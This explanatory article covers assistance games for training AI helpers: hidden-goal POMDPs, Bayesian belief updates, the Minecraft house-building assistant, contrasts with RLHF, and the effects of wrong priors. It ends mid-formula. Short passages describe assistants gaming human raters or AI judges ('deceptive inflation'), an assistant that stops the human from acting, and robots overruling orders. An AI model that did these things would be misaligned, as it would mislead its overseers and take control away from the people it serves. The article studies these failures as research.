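# Training assistants by reinforcement learning when the human's reward is unknown

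## Assisting a person whose goal is hidden

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an AI assistant that helped real players build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing their plans. Some of the early work hardly depended on the plan. Once a player had marked an outline on the ground, the assistant could dig out the foundation inside it. Later choices needed more guessing. The assistant used the existing part of a roof to work out how to continue it while the player worked on something else. When it built the walls one block too high and the player knocked a block off the top, it applied the correction to the whole wall and removed the rest of the row.

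The assistant trained in simulation. Each practice episode began with a randomly chosen house plan that a simulated human could see but the assistant could not. The assistant earned reward when the building came closer to the plan. The hidden goal could also be the dish someone means to cook, the folder where someone means to save a file, or the tests a piece of code should pass. In every case, the assistant has to act sensibly before it knows what the person wants, and learn more as it goes.

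### Policies, rewards and beliefs

A policy takes in what the actor has seen so far and gives a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores one step. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. These methods aim to maximize total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish, so a policy can learn to take actions that earn less reward now but lead to more later.

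The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the actor sees the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the actor cannot see the whole state. The helper at the building site faces a POMDP because it can see the blocks but not the plan, which determines whether a given block helps or gets in the way.

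In a POMDP the actor works from a belief, a probability distribution over whatever it cannot see. The belief it starts with is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update it: multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely the new observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If $\theta$ stands for the person's goal, $b(\theta)$ for the helper's belief in it, and $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ for the probability that a person with that goal takes action $a^H$ in state $s$, the new belief is

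$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

One small action can reveal a lot about a person's goal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of houses have walls four blocks high and the rest have walls three blocks high. The helper builds a stretch of wall to four blocks, and the person breaks one off the top. Someone who wants three blocks might do this at that moment with probability 0.5, say, while someone who wants four would do it only by mistake, with probability 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the helper's belief that the person wants low walls rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.1/0.116, or about 86%. If a correct change to the building scores one point and a wrong one loses a point, the correction raises the expected score for breaking another top block from −0.6 to about +0.72.

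The result depends heavily on 0.5 and 0.02, which are guesses about how people behave. A helper who thought people break blocks at random, whatever their plan, would have learned nothing from the same blow.

### The assistance game

An assistance game brings the person in as a second player. A human and an assistant act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the quantity that the reward depends on. (Many papers call the assistant the robot, hence the letter R.) In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the game has these parts:

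- a set of states $S$, which for the house means the blocks, the players' positions and what they are carrying;
- a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and another, $A^R$, for the assistant;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, where a single $\theta$ fixes what the human wants in one episode;
- a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ over the starting state and the reward parameters, whose $\theta$ part is the reward prior;
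- a transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R)$, which gives the chances of each next state once both players have acted;
- a shared reward $R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

An episode starts with a draw of $s_1$ and $\theta$. At each of $T$ steps both players choose an action, both receive the reward, and the world moves on. The human's policy is $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$: the human looks at the current state, knows the goal, and acts. The assistant's policy is $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history up to that point, meaning every state so far, including the present one, and every action that either player has taken. If $r_t$ stands for the shared reward that both players receive at step $t$, the score for a pair of policies is their joint expected return:

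$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right].$$

The expectation averages over the players' choices, the world's chance events, and the draw of $\theta$. The assistant's score therefore depends on how well it does across all the goals in the prior, weighted by how common they are, so a policy that serves one kind of person perfectly may still score badly. For a given human policy, an assistant policy that maximizes $J$ is called a best response. Finding one is a single-agent problem in which $\theta$ is the part of the state that the assistant cannot see.

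The assistant's policy takes $h_t$ as input, but not $\theta$. During training, the simulator uses $\theta$ to compute every reward, and the learning algorithm uses those rewards to adjust the policy. If $\theta$ were also an input to the policy, the trained assistant would be useless with a real person, because nobody could supply that person's $\theta$.

The assistant also needs the history as an input, because the same current state can call for different actions. A wall three blocks high looks the same whether the person has not yet built a fourth row or has just torn one down, but the right next move is different.

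### Where the idea came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model the problem as a "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. At the start of an episode, a person picks one goal from a finite set. The person and the assistant then take turns acting, and the assistant can observe everything except the goal. The problem can be thought of as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts in one of them without knowing which, and stays there until the episode ends. The problem's description includes the person's policy, just as it includes the physics of the world, and this policy "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant can usually choose to do nothing, which is often wise when it cannot yet tell what would help.

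*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, to learn what people want. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the human gets coffee. The more serious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is acting alone and efficiently, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone else to do it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask about a button or practise making a cup.

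Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in the game. Both players know the prior over $\theta$ and receive the same reward, but only the human sees the actual value of $\theta$. The game needs no added bonus for teaching or learning, because a human who makes the goal clearer gets better help, and a robot that understands the goal earns more reward for both. They describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of this game in which $\theta$ encodes a goal state and the human is treated as part of the environment, so the model cannot represent the human's incentive to teach.

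In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the simplest base case of an assistance game, and said that our real situation has many people, changing rewards and far more hidden information. But Laidlaw and colleagues treat the term as an earlier name for assistance games in general. They define the full two-player game but hold the human's policy fixed while they train the assistant, so in practice their setup is close to the one Fern and colleagues described.

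Rohin Shah and colleagues built on both models in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They kept the formalism largely unchanged and asked why anyone should prefer it to the obvious alternative of learning what people want and then optimising that.

### How it differs from learning a reward and then optimising it

The best-known form of the alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare an AI system's responses, a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to get high scores from the reward model. Lawrence Chan's *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) describes RLHF as the default by 2022, and as much cruder than what the assistance-game researchers had proposed, because no human acts alongside the AI during training and the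 method doesn't represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah used a pie to explain how an assistance game differs from a system with one module that works out the reward and another that then optimises it. Alice is at the office and cannot be reached, and her robot has to bake for her without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so a sensible robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and then adds it. The two-module system cannot express this plan, because asking the question belongs to the first module and making the crust to the second. An assistant in an assistance game can, because it has a single policy that covers both.

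Making the crust is also a simple case of hedging, since the work pays off under every goal the robot still considers possible. Because the same policy chooses both questions and actions, the assistant has reason to ask only what bears on its plans. Shah's example of the opposite is a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function and eventually asks where they would like to hide if aliens landed. The answer is part of $\theta$, but it is very unlikely to matter.

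A robot can answer many of its questions about a person's goal by watching their ordinary behaviour. If the person begins to gather ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl within the same episode, without a separate demonstration phase. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* makes a related criticism of the standard methods, which often require people to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information would help. It contrasts this with how people explain a goal to each other, where they keep communicating as they watch how the other responds.

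Training on ratings also differs from an assistance game in what it rewards. A rater can only score what the rater notices, so an assistant trained on ratings gains by looking good as well as by being good. Scott Emmons, in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), discusses a formal version called deceptive inflation, which concerns a person's belief about how much reward the AI system earned. The definition is based on whether training has inflated that belief relative to a reference policy, which supplies an ordinary level of human error. In an assistance game, the reward comes from $\theta$, not from anyone's impression. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant scored on tests that the human cannot see. It gains from finding bugs even if the human would never have noticed them, and gains nothing from persuading the human that the code works. This holds only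 to the extent that the training computes the reward from $\theta$. If another AI model judges whether the assistant met a goal written out in words, the assistant can again gain by looking good to that judge.

Shah cautioned that the whole comparison concerns what the finished system does, not how it was trained. Methods that learn from human feedback could also produce an assistant that asks questions and hedges. The 2020 paper's arguments are about agents that are already optimal, and the paper does not explain how to obtain one.

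Some people who worked on the idea doubt how well it works in practice. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that the methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for very capable systems. Chan thinks the formalisms were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. The Minecraft assistant is some evidence that the approach can be practical, at least in one fairly rich game, but it provides little evidence about whether the theory is fruitful.

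### What the method takes for granted

Anyone who trains an assistant in this way relies on several assumptions.

- The human knows $\theta$. Chan found this strange even as an intern working on the subject in 2017, since people often cannot say whether they like durian until they have tried it. In the basic game the human starts out with full knowledge of the goal and has nothing to discover about it.
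- $\theta$ stays fixed for the whole episode. A person who changes their mind about the roof halfway through is outside the model. The assumption is not essential to the general idea: Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference change from one round to the next. Even so, the whole sequence of preferences has to be settled before play begins, and they prove that learning to assist runs into basic limits if preferences can react to what happened in earlier rounds.
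- The prior covers what the person wants. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero however plainly the person points to it. One response is to do without goals altogether: *AvE* (2020) adds a term to the assistant's reward for the human's empowerment, roughly how much influence the person has over what happens next.
- The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the human does. Fern and colleagues say that they assumed a fully visible world for simplicity and that one could relax it.
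- The human model is accurate. Training needs a stand-in for the person, a rule that gives the probability of each human action for every situation and every $\theta$, and the assistant learns to read real people as if they followed that rule. Fern and colleagues expected designers to lack such a rule at the outset, because an assistant has to serve many people it has never met, and they proposed to start from the assumption that people act nearly optimally and to correct it by watching each user.

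## Writing assistance as a training problem

An assistance game has two policies, the human's and the assistant's, and a designer who wants a good assistant policy has to decide how to handle the human's. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, sort the options by which policies the designer already knows. A designer who knows both can only simulate them together. One who knows only the assistant's policy can work out how people would behave around it, such as how they type when autocorrect is on. One who knows neither has to find both at once, which is often intractable. Assistant training usually treats the human policy as known. The designer builds a model of the human, holds it fixed, and searches for the assistant policy that scores best with it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this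 search is a single-agent problem, called an assistance POMDP.

### From two players to one

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the conversion with a cooking task. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and both earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal the human wanted. In the simplified version, the human considers only her recipe and what is already on the counter, and ignores what the robot has done or might do.

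The first step in turning this into a problem for the robot alone is to add the recipe $\theta$ to the state. The state in the game was the counter, $s$, and the state in the POMDP is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The robot sees $s$ but not $\theta$, which never changes during an episode.

Next, the human becomes part of the environment. From the robot's position, bread that appears because the human sliced it is one more thing that the world does with a certain probability. If the robot takes action $a^R$, the chance that the human does $a^H$ and the pair moves to $(s', \theta')$ is

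$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbf{1}[\theta' = \theta].$$

The first factor is the human model. The second is the physics of the kitchen, unchanged from the game. The third equals 1 if the recipe stays the same and 0 otherwise, so the human cannot change their mind about the recipe.

The robot also observes the human's action, so the action both changes what is on the counter and gives evidence about the recipe. A tomato is strong evidence for soup, while bread is weaker evidence for a sandwich because the soup needs some too. A policy in this setting is a plan with branches. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat, then adds a second slice if the human responds with bread, adds more tomatoes if she responds with tomatoes, and does nothing if she responds with meat.

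The reward is still $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which counts what the human achieves as well as what the assistant achieves. The quantity to maximize is still the joint expected return $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$, now with $\pi_H$ held constant. Keeping the reward shared matters because, as Laidlaw and colleagues warn, an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

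A fixed human model can still respond to the assistant by answering a question or knocking down a misplaced wall, provided that the state or the model's other inputs record the question or the wall. But it cannot adopt a different rule because the assistant has adopted a different policy. Malik and colleagues point out that if the human plans around what the assistant will conclude from her actions, the dynamics change whenever the assistant's plan changes, and the problem is no longer a POMDP of this kind.

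Holding the human fixed also makes the problem much smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already reduced the full game, in which the human is free to choose her policy, to a single POMDP. At each step, an imaginary coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human's action for each possible $\theta$. In the cooking task each player has four actions, so with two recipes there are $4^2 = 16$ rules and the coordinator has $4 \times 16 = 64$ choices per step. With ten recipes it would have about 4.2 million. If the human model is fixed, the robot has four choices per step however many recipes there are.

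### The belief update

The assistant starts an episode with the reward prior as its belief. (If the starting state already gives something away, the starting belief is $p(\theta \mid s_1)$.) After it sees the human take action $a_t^H$ in state $s_t$, the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta} b_t(\theta')\,\pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta')}.$$

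This is Bayes' rule with the rescaling written out. The transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R)$ is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. It would not cancel if the world behaved differently depending on the goal. Fern and colleagues allow for that in their version, partly because it makes it convenient to treat a person's messages as changes to the state.

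The assistant's own action also drops out, because the assistant chose it without access to $\theta$ and it therefore carries no information about $\theta$. But the assistant can choose actions that make the human's next move more informative, most simply by asking a question.

If the human model has memory, the whole history $h_t$ replaces $s_t$ in the formula. This matters in practice because Laidlaw and colleagues found that a network with memory predicted their Minecraft players better than one that saw only the current state.

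If the human model has no memory, the assistant needs nothing from the past beyond its belief and the current state. It should therefore behave the same way after any two histories that lead to the same counter and the same belief. A trained network doesn't have to apply the formula explicitly, but to be a best response it has to act as if it did.

### One training episode

The POMDP defines what a good assistant would do, and reinforcement learning searches for such an assistant by running the POMDP many times. In the Minecraft version, an episode runs as follows.

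1. The simulator draws $\theta$ from the reward prior, which here means picking a house at random from a training set.
2. It shows $\theta$ to the human model only. The human's network and the assistant's both take in a description of every location in the grid, but only the human's includes the block that the plan calls for there.
3. Both players act, and the simulated world responds, until they finish the house or 1,500 steps have gone by.
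4. The simulator scores each step with the true $\theta$. It counts how many blocks someone would still have to place or break to complete the house. An action that lowers the count earns +1, and one that raises it costs 1.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the assistant in the direction of a higher score and leaves the human model alone. The next episode begins with a new house.

(In practice the software runs many worlds in parallel and pauses them partway through to update the assistant, but the flow of information is the same.)

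The same loop can be used outside Minecraft. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, two agents collect objects of two classes on a grid. One agent observes $\theta$, which is either (1, 0) or (0, 1) and specifies which class to collect. Both agents get +1 for each object of the right class and −1 for each object of the wrong class.

The assistant learns in two ways, at different speeds. Over thousands of episodes, the rewards change its policy. Within one episode, the policy stays more or less the same while the assistant gains information about that episode's $\theta$. When a real person uses the assistant, the first kind of learning usually stops because there is no longer a reward to learn from, but the assistant still learns about that person's $\theta$, which is what it was trained to do.

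### A reward the assistant cannot see

In simulation, the trainer sets the goal and so can compute the reward, even if the assistant never sees that goal. Outside the simulation, the trainer usually doesn't know the goal. Gori and colleagues note that an assistant usually has no direct access to its user's reward.

In principle, real people could replace the human model during training, with the trainer assigning each of them a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned houses to their participants as goals, but only to test a finished assistant. On TalkRL, Rohin Shah predicted that an agent trained with a reasonably varied set of humans for a million episodes would be good at working with people. Nobody can get that much human play, so training has to use a human model instead.

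Every $\theta$ in the simulation must be specified in a form that a program can score against. A grid of blocks works, but "a cosy cottage" works only if someone also builds a judge of cosiness. The human model must also be able to act on any $\theta$ in the set, because if it behaved the same way whatever the goal, the assistant could only learn to serve an average person.

The simulation must also hide $\theta$ from the assistant, except for what the human's behaviour reveals. The reward is the easiest leak to overlook. If the assistant places a block and then receives +1 as an input, it learns that the plan contains that block, but a real player will never send it such a number. The learning algorithm may use the rewards, and may even use $\theta$ as labels for training the assistant to predict goals, as long as the policy takes neither as input.

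### Cake or pie

A small example shows what the loop rewards. A person wants either cake or pie, and the prior is 0.7 for cake and 0.3 for pie. Cooking the right dish earns +1 and cooking the wrong one earns −1. The assistant can cook at once, or it can first ask one question at a cost of 0.1. The human model gives the right answer nine times in ten. (The numbers are invented.)

If the assistant cooks at once, it should make cake, and its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

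If the assistant asks, the person may say "cake" because they want cake and answer correctly (probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or because they want pie and answer wrongly (probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). After that reply, the assistant's probability that the person wants cake is therefore 0.63/0.66. The calculation for "pie" works the same way.

| Reply | Probability of reply | Belief after it | Best dish | Expected score for the dish |
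|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cake" | 0.66 | cake 0.955 | cake | 0.909 |
| "pie" | 0.34 | pie 0.794 | pie | 0.588 |

The dish is worth 0.66 × 0.909 + 0.34 × 0.588 = 0.8 on average, weighted by how often each reply comes. Subtracting 0.1 for the question makes asking first worth 0.7, well above 0.4. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would miss this, because the question itself scores −0.1 and the benefit comes a step later.

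A reply of "pie" is as reliable as a reply of "cake", but it produces a weaker belief because the prior favours cake. The prior also affects whether to ask again. Suppose the rules allowed a second question and the person's mistakes were independent. After "cake", the assistant should cook without asking again, because even a second reply of "pie" would only return it to the prior, and it would still make cake. After "pie", a second question is worth asking because it raises the expected remaining score from 0.588 to 0.70.

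How reliable do the replies have to be for the first question to pay? If they are right with probability $q$ and the assistant follows them, asking is worth $q - (1 - q) - 0.1 = 2q - 1.1$. That beats 0.4 only when $q$ is above 0.75. Between 0.7 and 0.75 the reply "pie" would still change which dish the assistant cooks, but the improvement does not cover the cost. From 0.5 up to 0.7 the assistant should make cake whatever the person says, so the question is a pure loss. (A person who was wrong more than three times in four would be worth asking again, because an assistant that knew this could do the opposite of what they said.)

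The training loop arrives at the same preference by averaging over episodes. In 1,000 episodes, the person wants cake about 700 times and pie about 300 times. A policy that always makes cake scores about 700 − 300 = 400 points. A policy that asks and follows the reply makes the right dish about 900 times and the wrong one about 100 times, loses 100 points for its questions, and ends with about 700. Single episodes can favor not asking, because in seven out of ten of them making cake at once scores 1, while asking scores at most 0.9.

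The example also gives a rough check for leaks of $\theta$. A policy that never asks can average at most 0.4, and one that asks can never score above 0.9, so a training run that averaged 0.95 would mean that the assistant had obtained $\theta$ in some way other than asking.

All these figures assume that the person matches the simulation. The best policy can change if the prior is wrong, if real replies are less reliable than simulated ones, or if the assistant can also wait and watch.

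### Reward learning as a restricted case

The cake-and-pie assistant finds out what the person wants and then acts on it. A system with separate modules for these two jobs could do equally well here, as long as it knew when a question was worth asking. Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that this two-module kind of reward learning is equivalent to assistance with added restrictions, even when the first module passes a full probability distribution over rewards to the second. The restrictions are that the episode must have two phases, the first for communication, and that the assistant asks no questions in the second.

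The split loses nothing under those restrictions because no evidence arrives after the handover to change the belief, so the acting system can replace it with an average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example. A human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the human, acting as if no robot existed, makes two paperclips. Then $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Ninety paperclips are worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for making 50 of each, and the robot needs only the mean to make this choice.

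Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers the reward from a human's demonstrations, solves a special case of the assistance problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the standard method is the robot's best response to one particular fixed human, an expert who demonstrates the task as if alone. In this case the human model is unusually simple, and the robot takes over after the demonstration.

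Without the restrictions, the best policy does things that the two-module design cannot. Shah's kitchen examples on TalkRL show three such behaviours, each of which follows from the POMDP.

Making Alice's pie crust before asking about the filling is a plan with branches, like the one for the robot with the bread and tomatoes. A household robot that skips irrelevant questions is like the cake-and-pie assistant, which doesn't ask again after "cake" because no answer could change its next action. A robot can help someone who has only begun to gather ingredients because $\pi_H$ covers everything the person does, including actions not meant as messages. Shah added that the robot can act confidently this early only if it knows enough about how the world works and what people are likely to want.

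People often suggested a compromise to Shah and his co-authors, in which the system alternates between the modules, perhaps learning the reward for ten steps, then acting for ten, and so on. The paper includes this arrangement, under the name interactive reward learning, to show that it doesn't work. The modules still don't exchange information about their plans, so the acting module cannot plan around what the next round of questions will reveal, which the pie-crust plan requires.

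On TalkRL, Shah said that computing an optimal assistant would require keeping a probability for every reward function Alice might have and updating all of them each time she acted. In the cake-and-pie example, there are only two probabilities. Minecraft has more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, too many for any computer to store in a list. Shah still thought that AI systems should reason in this integrated way, but did not plan to work further on the mathematics and left it to others to develop algorithms that solve the problem directly.

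Fern and colleagues proved that helping a person with a hidden goal is computationally hard in the worst case, even though the goal is fixed for the whole episode and the assistant can observe everything else. Deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given score is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The problem remains this hard even in a deterministic world, which would make an ordinary POMDP easier, because the person's unpredictable choices can supply the randomness. The proof relies on cases in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over, and Fern and colleagues regard such cases as quite unlike the ones that real assistants would meet.

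## Choosing the possible rewards and their prior

Before training, the designer decides what kind of object $\theta$ is, which values the simulator draws, and how often it draws each one. These choices limit what the assistant can learn about a person. In the cake-and-pie example, $\theta$ is one of two dishes, so the assistant can learn which dish someone wants, but not that they want it without nuts.

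### Five ways to write down a goal

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, $\theta$ had about ten or fewer possible values in most earlier assistance games, and the goals were things like collecting lemons or gemstones. With so few goals, a program can store a probability for each and apply Bayes' rule exactly. Richer forms of $\theta$ cover more of what people want, but each still misses some of it.

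| $\theta$ is | Easy to learn | Impossible to learn |
|---|---|---|
| one goal from a short list | which goal it is, often after an action or two | any goal that is not on the list |
| weights on features such as time, cost and noise | how someone trades one feature against another | anything that no feature measures |
| a target layout | which part goes where | that the person cares more about some parts, or doesn't mind about others |
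| tests that code must pass | what the program should do on those inputs | whatever the tests leave out, such as readability |
| a written intent | most things that people can put into words | details that are missing from the text, since a judge cannot score them |

With feature weights, the reward is a weighted sum, $R(s, a; \theta) = \theta \cdot \phi(s, a)$, where $\phi(s, a)$ lists the measured features of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Because the same weights apply everywhere, if someone takes a slow, cheap train on Monday, the assistant learns something about which hotel to suggest on Friday. With a list of goals, the assistant can learn about one choice from another only if the designer builds that link into the prior.

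Laidlaw and colleagues suggest tests and written intents for language-model assistants. To use written intents, a designer would collect a large set of task descriptions, possibly from logs of real chats, and prompt a language model to play a person with one of those tasks. At the end of the conversation, a second model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This covers far more tasks than a list would, but the reward is only as good as the judge.

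### The Minecraft game

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their house-building assistant in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. The game's $\theta$ is a target layout, a second grid that gives the right block for each location. At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 actions, partly because placing a block requires specifying both a location and a block type. Only a small share are possible at any moment, because players have a limited reach and can't break air.

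The reward for a step is the reduction in edit distance to the plan, which is the number of placements and breakages still needed. If the plan calls for wood where there is now air, placing stone gives a reward of −1, because someone will have to break the stone before placing the wood. If the person breaks the stone, both players get a reward of +1.

Without discounting, these gains and losses add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A mistake that somebody repairs therefore loses only time, and the reward subtracts nothing for the person's effort or annoyance. Every block also counts equally, so one above the front door matters no more than one in the back wall.

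The house plans come from CraftAssist, a dataset that other researchers collected by asking people to build any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a one-block gap on every side of the house, which limits it to 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, and they scaled down houses up to twice that size. They used separate sets of houses for training and testing. They also wanted tasks that require different amounts of knowledge about the plan. An assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the plan, but it needs to know the details to add the final decorations.

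Most of the roughly $10^{400}$ possible plans must be jumbles of blocks that nobody would build. If the simulator drew all the plans equally often, the right block in one location would be independent of the right block in the next, so a player who knocked a block off the top of a wall would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the row. One correction can be informative about a whole wall only because people tend to build walls with level tops and the prior includes that regularity.

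Taken literally, a prior made up of the training houses gives every test house a probability of zero. The assistant can still help with new houses because its network predicts a probability for each block type at each location, 11,000 numbers in all, instead of storing a list of plans. These predictions can use whatever a new house has in common with the training houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues assigned real players houses from the test set, so no assistant had trained on them. But these houses came from the same dataset as the training goals, so the tests provide little evidence of how the assistant would treat someone building something other than a house, such as a bridge.

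### When the prior is wrong

A wish that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and the assistant may become more and more confident in something else. Suppose the simulator only ever drew cake, with probability 0.7, and pie, with probability 0.3, and a real person wants a tart. The human model allows for slips of the tongue: someone who wants cake says "tart" with probability 0.02, and someone who wants pie says it with probability 0.08, because pies and tarts are easier to mix up. The person says "tart" three times, and the assistant treats each reply as independent evidence. (As before, the numbers are invented.)

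| Times the person has said "tart" | Belief in pie, if tart started at 0% | Belief in tart, if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 19% |
| 2 | 87% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 98% |

In the last column, tart has a prior probability of 1%, cake and pie share the other 99% in the same proportion as before, and someone who wants a tart says so nine times in ten. That 1% is enough for the assistant to conclude by the second reply that the person wants a tart. If tart has a prior probability of zero, the assistant becomes more certain that the person wants pie each time they repeat themselves.

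The prior can also lead to bad behavior when it includes every wish but assigns them the wrong probabilities. In the original example, there are two dishes, replies are right nine times in ten, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1. If the prior for cake is 0.9 instead of 0.7, making cake at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Asking is worth only 0.7, because even a reply of "pie" would leave the two dishes equally likely. So the trained assistant never asks. If real people are evenly divided, it makes the wrong dish half the time and earns 0 on average, while an assistant that asked and followed the reply would earn 0.7.

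This problem doesn't show up in the training score. In simulation, the assistant that never asks averages 0.8, while the assistant that asks averaged 0.7 under the original prior. The score is higher because a narrow prior makes the task easier.

The opposite mistake loses much less reward in this example. If the designer trains with an even prior and 90% of real people want cake, the assistant asks an unnecessary question and earns 0.7 instead of the possible 0.8. This suggests that a designer in doubt should spread the prior more widely, but the loss stays small only if the assistant can find out what it needs to know.

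*AvE* tested an assistant with different sets of candidate goals. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant, which could move blocks, had to infer from the person's movements where they wanted to go. When the assistant considered two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person arrived in all 100 trials. The success rate was 55% when the two candidates might not include the real goal, and 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, even though that set always included the real one.

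In the failures, the assistant moved a block on top of the goal while it was uncertain or mistaken about the goal. The person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed like that until time ran out. A real person would presumably have tried something else, but the simulated person had no way to signal a problem.

### Features that nobody included

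When the reward is defined by feature weights, leaving out a feature is equivalent to giving a goal zero probability. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. The person knows the weights $\theta$ but sometimes gives a poor order, with worse orders less likely. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

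If the robot's model is correct and it uses the average of its belief about the weights, its expected reward is never below that of blind obedience. It can do better only by disobeying the person's mistaken orders, so if the person never gives a poor order, the best robot always obeys.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong features. These robots used a simpler estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the right ones, but it still eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than by just following orders.

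Suppose three paths are one, two and three kilometres long, and someone orders the robot to take the middle one because it follows a river. If the robot's model of reward includes only length, it will prefer the first path if it decides that short paths are good, and the third if it decides that long paths are good. No weight on length makes the middle path the best, so the robot will overrule the order however often the person repeats it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general result that a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences indefinitely keeps a positive probability of acting suboptimally.

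The same example suggests how to detect missing features. A robot with a complete set of features can nearly always find weights that make a single order look best, so if it estimates the weights from one order alone, the action it chooses should match that order. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of the reward. For each order, it also checked whether an estimate based only on that order would have led to the same action. If the actions differed too often, the robot treated this as a sign of missing features and kept obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

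The check works only if the assistant has orders to fall back on. In the Minecraft game the person gives none, so an assistant that discovered a gap in its model would need another safe option, such as doing nothing. The experiments were also simple, with ten actions per step, random feature values and no consequences carried over between steps. Still, they suggest, like the cake-and-pie example, that it is better to include too much than too little.

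### Deriving a prior from a stated reward

A designer who cannot list everything that people might want can often write down a reward that seems about right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose to treat this stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers have particular situations in mind, and tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in those situations. If $\tilde{w}$ is the vector of stated weights and $w$ is a candidate for the true weights, then

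$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right),$$

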